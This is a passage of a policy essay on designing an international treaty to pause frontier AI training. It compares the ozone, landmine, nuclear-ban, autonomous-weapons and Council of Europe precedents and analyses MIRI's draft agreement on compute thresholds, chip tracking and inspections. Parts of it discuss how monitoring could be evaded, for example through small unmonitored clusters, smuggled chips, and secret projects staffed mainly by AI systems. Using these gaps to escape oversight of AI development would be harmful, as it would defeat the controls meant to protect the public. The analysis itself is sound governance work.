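| 0 | 17 | 14 | 17 | 2 |
| 1 | 19 | 16 | 16 | 7 |
| 2 | 21 | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| 3 | 23 | 20 | 14 | 17 |
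| 4 | 25 | 22 | 13 | 22 |

Without the restriction, a country always gets 3 more by staying out than by joining, so nobody joins, and each country gets 17 when it could have had 22. With the restriction, a country is still better off staying out if only two others have joined, but better off joining once three have.

The group may never get to three, because the first country to join alone would get 2 points. Requiring a minimum number of ratifications removes that risk, since no country has to act until enough others have committed. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this on groups of five German students. When a single vote was enough to impose the restriction, 19 of 20 groups tried it and 15 coordinated well. When it took three votes, and those who voted for it had to contribute, 19 groups tried it and almost all succeeded. Students playing for a few euros are weak evidence about governments,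 but the result helps explain why Article 16 and Article 4 worked well together.

Threats to restrict trade often fail because the restrictions also hurt the country that imposes them. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that the ozone threat was credible because the parties had their own reason to carry it out, since they feared that CFC production would otherwise move to countries outside the treaty. The threat also deterred cheating. When Russia signalled in the 1990s that it would not comply, the other parties hinted at trade restrictions, and that worked. In Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), Barrett adds that the fund made the agreement fair, since poor countries could join at no net cost. In Barrett's view, the threat was also legitimate because every party had a voice in the process that produced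 it.

The order in which states ratified seems to fit the theory. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner 2016) uses ratification dates to estimate how governments influenced one another. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an earlier version as showing that early ratifications led other states to ratify.

But the trade restriction probably doesn't explain why the founders joined. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* cites calculations by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that cutting CFCs was worth the cost for most countries, and that some influential ones would have gained even by acting alone. If that is right, the United States had good reason to cut CFCs whatever other countries did, and the threat of trade restrictions persuaded countries that joined later. A pause treaty has the opposite problem, because the two countries that would have to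 found it are the hardest to recruit.

### Why AI is a harder case

DeSombre shows that chemical companies did not yet have substitutes for CFCs when the Montreal Protocol was negotiated, contrary to the common assumption that existing substitutes made agreement easy. DuPont, a leading American producer, had dropped most of its research on substitutes around 1980 and resumed it in 1986, when international rules began to look likely. The first competitively priced substitutes reached the market in 1988. Many others cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, and companies developed them only because the treaty guaranteed customers.

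Supporters of a pause could reasonably hope for something similar, because companies that could not train larger models would have more reason to work on making AI safe, or on specialised systems that need less computing power. But DuPont could sell a new refrigerant to the same customers for the same use, while frontier AI companies compete to sell greater general ability, which a pause would hold back. Nobody knows how long it would take to make such ability safe.

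DuPont and the main American trade group also backed international rules during the talks. They expected strict regulation at home with or without a treaty and did not want foreign competitors to escape it. Amodei's position that the American industry should pause only if China does is similar, but Anthropic does not face an American law that could stop its training runs. A credible domestic limit might do more to win AI companies' support for a treaty than any clause in the treaty.

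The biggest difference between CFCs and AI is how much countries expect to gain by staying out of a treaty. In Barrett and Dannenberg's example, a country gains 3 by staying out and risks losing 12 in trade. If staying out were worth more than 12, no country would join even if all the others had. Many American and Chinese officials expect AI to decide which country is the most powerful in the world, which no government expected of CFCs. The United States and China are also so important to world trade that shutting either out would be extremely expensive for everyone else.

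Governments will also find it harder to agree on the evidence about AI. After 1987, scientists could measure chlorine and ozone in the atmosphere, and governments tightened the limits as the results came in. Scientists have no comparable way to measure how close developers are to losing control of an AI system.

The ozone treaties could also move slowly because the ozone layer was thinning slowly. Eight years passed between the Vienna Convention and the first required cut below 1986 levels. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) contrasts this with the speed of AI development and proposes reversing the Vienna model. A limit on training compute would apply from the first day, and the parties would decide later when to relax it. This is sensible, but it gives up the main attraction of a framework convention, which is that governments can sign it before they are ready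 to stop anything.

### Lowering a compute threshold by vote

Adjustment is the ozone feature that an AI treaty needs most. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10^23 after three years just to stay equally strict. An amendment that each state had to ratify would arrive too late. (The levels that the MIRI draft proposes are a separate question.)

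The voting rule would be hard to agree on. If the drafters copied the 1987 formula and required two-thirds of the parties, together holding at least half of the computing power, China would object because the United States could block any change and China could not. The United States would object to giving each state one vote, since countries with hardly any chips could then impose limits on American companies. Drafters could adapt the London solution of separate majorities by requiring the consent of both the United States and China, but then either could stop the threshold from falling.

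A better model is Article 2(4). The treaty could contain a schedule under which the threshold falls every year unless the United States and China both agree to halt it. Each country would still have a veto, but only over loosening the schedule. The US Senate would have to approve years of future cuts in advance, which is a lot to ask, although it did approve the ozone protocol knowing that the parties could tighten it. AI companies would fight the schedule because it would make their spending on data centres riskier, although they could still use those data centres to run existing models. A government that came to regret the schedule could withdraw. No state has ever left either ozone treaty, as Finke notes, but none has had as much to gain by leaving as that government would.

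The Montreal Protocol listed halons in 1987 but only required a freeze, and the parties later phased them out through adjustments. An AI treaty could also list everything that might need a limit, such as the training a model gets after it learns to predict text or the total number of chips a company owns, and set loose limits on most of it at first. Limits on anything left off the list would have to wait for an amendment and a new round of ratifications.

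### Selling chips only to parties

The ozone protocol's trade restrictions mainly blocked imports from countries outside the treaty. For AI, restricting exports would be more powerful, because training a frontier model requires chips that only a few companies make. If the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea sold advanced chips and chipmaking machines only to parties, most other countries would have a strong reason to join. Few of them could afford a frontier training run anyway, so they would give up little to keep their supply. The threat would also be credible for Barrett's reason, since a country that had stopped training would not want to equip one that was still training.

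The threat of exclusion has lost much of its force with China, which already faces American chip restrictions and is building its own industry. Access to chips might work better as a reward for joining. Many in Washington would oppose that, because China could stockpile the chips and use them if it left the treaty, but they might accept sales of chips that inspectors could monitor. Nvidia would presumably like to regain the Chinese market, but it could well oppose the treaty as a whole, because a pause would reduce demand for training chips everywhere.

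Export limits would not work without Taiwan, but few governments recognise it as a state and China would not let it sign. A treaty could instead adapt the exemption that Colombia used and treat any government that proved it was following the rules as if it had joined. The text would have to avoid the word "State", which the ozone protocol uses.

Smuggling would be more dangerous under an AI treaty than it was with CFCs, because one large cluster of smuggled chips could be enough for a forbidden training run. In the mid-1990s, industry estimates suggested that up to 20% of the CFCs in use came from the black market, partly because factories in developing countries could still make them legally. The ozone layer could survive that, though DeSombre quotes an American official who thought 10% cheating might be enough to stop CFC levels from falling.

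An AI treaty could not copy the Montreal Protocol's ten-year delay for developing countries, because companies would rent or build data centres wherever the limit did not yet apply. The protocol's fund for those countries is easier to adapt. Most governments in the UN Dialogue wanted help with AI more than limits on it, and rich parties could pay for computing power and access to existing models without anyone having to train a larger one.

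## Treaties made without the great powers, and talks they can block

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the first test ban together, and the United States helped create the ozone protocol. Governments have also made treaties that the most powerful states opposed, including the bans on landmines and nuclear weapons. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have so far stayed in a forum where any state can block a decision. Negotiators of a European convention on AI kept the United States in the talks by requiring less of every party.

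| Process | How states adopt the text | Time taken | United States, Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban | Two-thirds vote if needed | 14 months from invitation to signature | None has joined |
| Nuclear prohibition treaty | Vote | Under seven months from mandate to text | None has joined |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Consensus | Twelve years, no treaty yet | All take part |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Members can vote but sought consensus | About two years | The US signed; Russia and China took no part |

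### The landmine ban

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980 restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians and soldiers alike. Its members decide by consensus. In May 1996 they finished a long review of their rules on landmines and still allowed antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them.

That October Canada invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa. At the end of the meeting Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to come back and sign a complete ban before the end of 1997. Austria wrote the draft. Only governments that had endorsed the aim of a total ban could take full part in the final talks in Oslo, where a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. The United States arrived late and asked for an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay, and permission to keep the small mines it scattered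 around anti-tank mines. The others refused, and President Clinton did not sign. In December 1997, 14 months after Axworthy's invitation, 122 governments signed the treaty. It needed forty ratifications, which could come from any states, and entered into force in March 1999.

Some countries that never joined the Mine Ban Treaty still partly follow it. The legal trade in antipersonnel mines has almost disappeared, although China, India, Russia and the United States all stayed out. The United States has hardly used these mines since the Gulf War of 1991, and in 2014 President Obama limited any future use to the Korean peninsula. It is hard to say how much of this the treaty caused. The United States had already banned exports in 1992, and since 2014 its policy has mostly depended on who was president. Trump dropped Obama's limits in 2020, and Biden restored them in 2022 but sent mines to Ukraine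 in 2024. The norm did not restrain Russia, which has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since 2022.

A landmine ban can also succeed in part. A country that clears its fields protects its farmers whether or not Russia joins. Recorded casualties worldwide fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to nine a day in 2013, though they have since risen to about 17. But a pause on AI training would achieve almost nothing if it left out the countries that train frontier models.

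In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland became the first states to give notice that they were leaving the treaty, and Poland's withdrawal took effect in February 2026. They left because Russia had attacked a neighbour and was using mines freely. Finke expects outsiders to put similar pressure on an AI agreement. Treaty law lets a party leave after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances, and Finke thinks a likely example is a non-member gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members.

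Ukraine could not leave in the normal way, because the treaty holds a country at war to its obligations until the war ends. In July 2025, Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not provide for. Drafters of a pause treaty might want a similar clause to stop members from leaving in a crisis, but Ukraine's example suggests that a government that feels threatened enough will find a way around it.

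### The ban on nuclear weapons

The campaign for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons copied the landmine campaign, with conferences on the human effects of the weapons and a negotiation that no state could veto. The UN General Assembly voted in December 2016 to open talks, and 122 states adopted the text in July 2017. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against it, and Singapore abstained. The treaty forbids its members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to host anyone else's. It entered into force in January 2021. Its more than 70 parties include none of the nine nuclear-armed states and no NATO members.

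The members gave up very little, since they had no nuclear weapons and nearly all had already promised not to acquire any. The treaty therefore fails Barrett's third test, whether a treaty makes states change their behaviour substantially. Supporters reply that it was meant to work indirectly. They argue that once most of the world has outlawed a weapon, owning it comes to be seen as shameful, and banks, voters and officials in the nuclear-armed states and their allies begin to act on that view.

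There is some evidence for this. In January 2018, six months after the vote, the large Dutch pension fund ABP said it would sell its investments in nuclear weapons producers, and mentioned changes in society, including at the international level. In June 2022 the treaty's members condemned all nuclear threats, whoever made them. That November the leaders of the G20, which includes the United States, Russia and China, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". The treaty's supporters think they influenced that wording, though Russia's threats over Ukraine would explain it just as well.

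Stronger evidence suggests that the treaty has not changed what governments do. The United States, Britain and France said on the day of the vote that they did not intend ever to join. China's arsenal grew from an estimated 270 warheads in 2017 to about 600 by 2025. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, has stayed out, although polls there have found large majorities for joining. Sweden voted for the text in 2017 but decided not to sign after the US defence secretary, James Mattis, reportedly warned that signing would harm military cooperation. If the norm has had an effect, it has mostly been on investors and the language of declarations.

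A norm against large training runs might do somewhat better. Unlike nuclear weapons laboratories, AI companies need customers, and they sell to the public worldwide. They also raise money from investors and compete for staff, many of whom already worry about the risks. But such norms take decades to develop, and a government that saw a training run as a matter of national security could shield the company from most of the pressure.

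### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The members of the CCW, the forum that had failed to ban landmines, first discussed such weapons in 2014. A formal group of experts began work in 2017 and agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. In 2021 the members could not agree to negotiate a treaty. In 2023 they asked the experts to draft elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding.

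UN Secretary-General António Guterres had already called for a binding treaty by 2026. In December 2024 the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, voted 166 to 3 for a non-binding resolution supporting further work. The United States voted in favour, but a year later it voted against a similar resolution, also non-binding.

In September 2026 the expert group finally agreed on a report. The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) says the Netherlands, which chaired the group, welcomed the agreement as a significant breakthrough. The report then went to a review conference of all 128 members in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. The conference was Guterres's last realistic chance to see real negotiations begin before his deadline.

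Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority nevertheless backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed what happened to the wording over the rest of the week:

| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol |
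| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
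| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold favours a treaty and clearly found the week infuriating, but other reports agree on the result. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the experts have two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write a text, and members will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the laws of war already cover these weapons, and its chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow's instructions did not allow negotiations of any kind.

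The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a significant step forward. In a statement published as the conference ended, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the outcome was disappointing but could have been much worse (*States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028*, 2026). The 2023 mandate covered only the elements of an instrument, and the experts may now write a whole one, which is a small advance for three years' work. Guterres's deadline can no longer be met, and armies are already using weapons with a good deal of autonomy in Ukraine and Sudan.

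Without the consensus rule, a mandate to negotiate would probably have passed. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states, about 77% of the CCW's members, as in favour of a binding instrument or open to one, and the Vienna Convention's default threshold is two-thirds. Some of the 98 were only "open", however, and might have backed away from a real vote. Under the consensus rule, the majority made repeated concessions during the night, while Russia gave up nothing and kept its veto over whatever the experts write. The majority could have walked out, as Canada did in 1996, but as long as it stayed it had nothing to threaten Russia with.

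Some observers and former military officials now want to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW, according to Reuters. Such a treaty would probably resemble the landmine ban, with many members and some effect on the arms trade, but without the largest armies. It could still be worth having, since each army that kept a human in control would make some attacks less likely to go wrong.

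### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU, that oversees the European human rights system. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel took part as observers in the talks that produced its Framework Convention on AI. They could not vote, but the treaty would have had little reach without them, so their objections had a lot of influence.

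The European Commission and the United States dominated the talks, according to Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), which is based partly on interviews with people involved. They disagreed most about whether the treaty should cover private companies. The United States wanted it to cover only governments' own use of AI, because Congress had not decided how to regulate companies and American negotiators did not want to get ahead of it. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position. The Commission wanted companies included and proposed letting states opt out of some duties for a limited time. The American alternative, an opt-in, won, according to National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?*

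Article 3 of the Council of Europe's convention (2024) requires each party to apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each party must "address risks and impacts", but can choose between applying the convention's principles in full and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen the first option and Ukraine the second. In an opinion published before the convention was final, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) called the separate treatment of companies a significant loophole and urged member states to opt for full coverage.

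The Europeans also wanted the concession on national security. The Commission asked for exemptions for national security, defence and research to match the EU's AI Act, which was still going through the legislature. The final text does not require parties to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it excludes national defence altogether. In ECNL's *Open letter to COE AI Convention negotiators* (2024), civil society groups had asked the negotiators to reject such blanket exemptions.

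The exemption for research matters more for a pause than either of these. The convention does not apply to AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore spend months training a model of any size before the convention applied to it. The convention also requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban, but only on certain uses of AI, and each government decides for itself which uses are bad enough to warrant one.

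Many European governments accepted this knowingly. Germany, France, Spain and others told their partners that broad participation mattered more than an ambitious text that few would join. Hoxtell points out that they gave up little, because the AI Act would bind companies in the EU whatever the convention contained. People in countries without such a law lost out, because a stricter treaty might have given them some protection.

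The concessions have so far produced mostly signatures. The convention had 21 by September 2026, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). The Dutch government's treaty record, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The Council of Europe calls the EU the convention's first party, but the convention is not yet in force. It needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member. Since no EU country has signed separately, those three will probably come from states such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

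The United States signed in September 2024, under President Biden. Trump administration officials reject global governance of AI, so American ratification is very unlikely for now. The negotiators weakened the text for a country that may never be bound by it, and the weaker text will apply to everyone who does join. Future negotiators could protect themselves by making concessions conditional on ratification. For example, an exemption might be open only to states that ratify within two years. If a government signed and then lost interest, the other members would still have the stronger rule.

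### What middle powers could still do

Governments that want a pause treaty therefore have to decide whether to give the United States and China a veto. If they do, the talks may run for a decade without producing a treaty. Negotiations without a veto may produce one within 14 months, but it may cover none of the training runs that worried those governments. All the other countries together have only about a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers.

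That limits what middle powers can achieve alone. These are countries such as Canada, Brazil, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which have real influence but cannot dictate terms to Washington or Beijing. Several control things that frontier AI needs, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and the fast memory for AI chips, most of which South Korean companies make. In theory, these countries could refuse to supply anyone who trained above a limit.

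In practice, the Netherlands and South Korea would hardly dare refuse to supply the United States, because they depend on American protection. Sweden's retreat from the nuclear ban shows how little it can take to change an ally's mind. The two countries could more easily refuse to supply China, but only with American encouragement, and Beijing would see the refusal as another American restriction.

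Access to customers is a safer source of pressure. A coalition could ban the sale and use of any model trained above an agreed limit, wherever the training took place. The EU has partly done this in its declaration on the Council of Europe convention, which covers private actors that place AI systems on the EU market or use them there. Suppose a company earned a quarter of its revenue in the coalition's countries. If it trained a larger model and lost that quarter, sales elsewhere would have to rise by a third to make up for it. That is a serious loss, but companies expect a new generation of models to increase sales by more than that. The coalition's own citizens would also have to keep using older models while American and Chinese users got newer ones. And a sales ban would not affect a model that an army trained for itself, or one that a company used only to speed up its own research.

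Middle powers would be much more useful alongside an agreement between Washington and Beijing, because they could stop developers from moving large training runs elsewhere. Under the Finke proposal, NATO members and China would start the treaty and then press everyone else to join. They would have much less persuading to do if a coalition of other countries had already banned oversized training runs within its borders. Most members of that coalition would give up little by adopting the ban early, though countries that hope to earn money by hosting data centres, such as the Gulf states, would be harder to convince.

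Smaller powers can also do preparatory work that the great powers neglect. In 1976, twenty years before the comprehensive test ban, Sweden persuaded the disarmament conference in Geneva to set up a group of seismologists from East and West. The group ran three worldwide trials of a monitoring network, and the treaty's verification system grew out of them. Norway or Canada could do something similar for AI by letting inspectors from several countries, including the United States and China, practise on one of its data centres. Neither the United States nor China would have to reveal anything of its own. The inspectors would learn how much they need to see to rule out a banned training run, and how much of that a company can tolerate showing.

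A middle-power coalition could also draft a treaty, as Austria did for landmines, but completing the text without the great powers would be risky. Once a hundred governments have signed a treaty, they are reluctant to reopen it, and the United States and China could dismiss it as something others had made without them, much as the nuclear powers dismissed the treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017. The coalition would do better to settle the definitions, inspection procedures and hosting rules, and leave the compute threshold blank until the United States and China, which have most of the computers, are ready to negotiate it.

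## The MIRI draft agreement

Researchers at MIRI have drafted in full the kind of treaty that a middle-power coalition might leave partly unwritten. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains fifteen articles, with notes on the reasons and precedents for each. The agreement would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, bring nearly all AI chips under inspection and restrict research that makes general AI more capable. It would last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which the researchers think could take decades. They call their numbers best guesses and expect negotiators to change them.

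### The limits on training

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval in advance, then monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The last rule mainly concerns models that developers finished before the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Governments can't recall those models, but they can stop companies from improving them much. People could keep using all the existing models, so services like ChatGPT would stay available.

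The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act adds extra duties. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a training run of that size costs about a million dollars and notes that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took four times as much computation. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting limits below current levels. Under it, the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

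A developer who wants to train in the middle band must hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site must then approve the run in writing. The developer may use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors can ask for copies of the partly trained model or pause the run. The technical staff can make exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for areas such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing.

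*Article IV*, an earlier and more lenient version of the clause, let the developer go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days. The newer rule would be hard to administer. At the same price per FLOP, training at the bottom of the middle band costs about $10,000, so a university in Brazil would need signatures from both Washington and Beijing for a fairly ordinary project.

### Two governments in charge

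The United States and China would form the Executive Council, which would act only when both agree. The council would appoint a Director-General to run the Coalition Technical Body, the staff who would track chips, review training runs and propose new limits. In an emergency, the Director-General could lower a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. This emergency procedure is faster than any procedure in the ozone treaties.

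Members outside the council would have little say. The council could amend the agreement for everyone, while other members could send recommendations and attend a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can react quickly, and they expect it to admit other powerful states. Countries such as India would probably insist on a seat before signing. In return for joining, they would gain access to AI hardware, since only members could buy AI chips or run large clusters of them.

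None of the fifteen articles sets a condition for entry into force. The obvious one is ratification by the two council members.

The draft handles Taiwan, which could not sign the treaty, better than most proposals do. Taiwan is also outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. The draft suggests a similar arrangement for chip factories.

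### Sixteen chips

The draft measures computing power in multiples of the H100, an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university laboratory owns.

The number 16 follows from the training limits. Chips rarely run at full speed, so suppose that these manage 50%:

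16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second

10^22 ÷ (8 × 10^15) = 1.25 × 10^6 seconds, or about two weeks

10^24 ÷ (8 × 10^15) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years

(The authors' estimates are half as long because they assume a less precise number format, which doubles the chips' speed.) An unmonitored cluster could therefore reach the monitoring threshold, but it would need years to reach the one at which training is banned.

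Article V gives members 120 days to bring every larger cluster under monitoring. The draft's own appendix sets a slower and more believable timetable. Inspectors would reach sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but would need two years to reach the smallest. Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres would stay where they are, while most clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would move into shared facilities, where their owners could use them remotely.

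Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and the council could cap yearly production. Even sales of chipmaking machines between members would need both governments' consent, because a chip is useful for only a few years but a factory could keep supplying a country with chips long after it left the agreement. China would still need American permission to buy the best machines, roughly as it does today.

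### Why a fixed threshold weakens

The table shows how fast a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP loosens if the computation needed for a given ability falls each year to a third, or to a tenth, of the previous year's amount.

| Years after the start | What a 10^24 run is worth in starting-year FLOP, at 3× a year | The same at 10× a year | Time for 16 chips to match a starting-year 10^24 model, at 3× a year |
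|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 4 years |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 16 months |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 10^26 | 5 months |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 10^27 | 8 weeks |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 10^29 | 6 days |

Both parts of the system fail together, because permitted training runs produce stronger models and clusters too small to monitor can do work that once required a large data centre.

The usual figure of 3× a year comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists similar rates for image recognition and for the fall in the price of running models. Estimates that include later training and better data are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% range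 of 2× to 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measured 16× to 60× for models released from 2023 to 2025 and projected about 20× for the following year.

These rates might not continue under a pause. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to a new network design, the transformer, and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both changes help more as training runs get larger. If that is right, a cap on computation would also slow the gains from algorithms. But the paper's experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and Epoch AI thinks much of the improvement comes from better data, which a cap would not affect. Negotiators should plan for a rate above 3×, because they can later relax a limit that proves too strict but can't undo the training of a dangerous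 model.

### Restricting research

The authors conclude that a lasting pause has to cover research as well as computation. Otherwise, they argue, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which may be impossible and which they think would be wrong anyway. Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut the computation needed for training by a factor of about seven.

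Article VIII restricts four kinds of work:

- training methods that make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- methods for spreading a training run across unmonitored sites
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

The technical body would sort this work into research it monitors and banned research. Members could not fund, host, publish or teach banned research. Research on specific applications, such as finding new drugs, would remain unrestricted.

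A ban would not stop every researcher. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that worldwide effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Assume that a tenth of the effort gives a tenth of the yearly progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the computation needed for a given ability normally falls 3× a year, a tenfold reduction takes about two years, and it would take 21 under the ban. If it normally falls 10× a year, the same reduction would take ten years instead of one. These estimates are probably too optimistic, since the remaining researchers would duplicate less of one another's work. Even so, they show why Article VIII matters to the drafters, who want restrictions that hold for decades, while a compute threshold alone might hold for a couple of years.

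### What inspectors could check

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' reports, checked against sales records | Who bought chips, and how many | Usable now |
| Satellite images and electricity use | Where large data centres are | Usable now |
| Visits, cameras and resident inspectors | Whether declared chips stay where they should | Usable now |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret sites and banned research | Usable now |
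| Slower data links between groups of chips | Whether chips can only run models, not train large ones | Small changes to existing equipment |
| Repeating part of a declared job | Whether a developer described its work truthfully | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Tamper-resistant monitors attached to chips | What the chips are doing | Perhaps two years of development |
| Automated review of code and of how people use AI | Banned research at declared organisations | Needs development |

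Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that the vast majority of the methods they studied needed years of work. They were still hopeful, because inspectors who can walk into a data centre often don't need the more advanced technology. As a fallback, the draft agreement requires owners to switch off any group of chips if inspectors can't tell what it is doing.

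Larger clusters are much easier to detect. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts before cooling, and a site like that is hard to hide. MIRI thinks intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000, is unsure about 1,000, and expects serious difficulty below 100. It concedes that clusters of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably, so the draft's lower limit is partly an aspiration. That is tolerable while such a cluster would need years to reach the banned level of training, but much less so once algorithms have improved.

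Supply-chain records would help inspectors trace chips but would have gaps. The paper estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and inspectors would have to find those by other means.

Banned research is harder to detect than banned training. Scher cites a finding that developers worked out about half of the new methods in two leading models with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Testing whether a method works at scale takes more computing power, so inspectors have a better chance of detecting it. They could also check the code of every large training run for methods invented after the ban.

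Few people do frontier AI research, which would make a secret project easier to detect. The authors estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. The head of an Amazon research laboratory said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large budget to build a frontier model. Rivals might notice if many of these people suddenly disappeared from public view, and any of them could become a whistleblower. The draft would void secrecy contracts that stop people from reporting violations and would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher ranks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work as the best ways to find a secret project.

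That advantage is shrinking as AI takes over research. Scher expects AI systems to be doing much of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips but hardly any people, so it would have fewer potential whistleblowers.

Inspections of suspected sites have a more basic flaw, which is that both council members must agree to each one. A country must open a site within 24 hours of the council's request, up to 20 times a year, but the United States and China could each block requests to inspect their own territory. The Soviet Union wanted the same veto in the 1958 nuclear test ban talks, and the 1996 test ban treaty left it out. Each country would have to rely on its own intelligence services and on the inspectors already stationed at declared sites. A fixed number of visits that neither side could refuse would be much better.

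### Enforcement and withdrawal

A member that suspects another of a violation can demand an explanation within five days. The council may then order extra monitoring, make the offender give up hardware or call for sanctions. The council's decisions must be unanimous, so the United States and China can each block any ruling against themselves.

Article XII is the real means of enforcement against those two. Any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage and air strikes on data centres. These are a last resort, and in most cases sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council would come first. The attacker must publish its reasons, limit the damage and stop once the threat is over, and other members promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues argue that frightened governments would do this anyway,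 so a treaty should make the threat clear and set limits on it. They cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

This is the most dangerous article in the draft. The threat of bombing a data centre might deter a small country, but an American strike on China, or the reverse, could start a war between nuclear powers. The evidence for an attack could also be wrong, as the Air Force's earthquake figures were during the test-ban talks, and the council would review the attack only afterwards. No government is likely to keep a promise to accept being bombed. Negotiators would do better to leave the article out, since states would keep whatever right of self-defence they already have and the treaty would not encourage them to use it.

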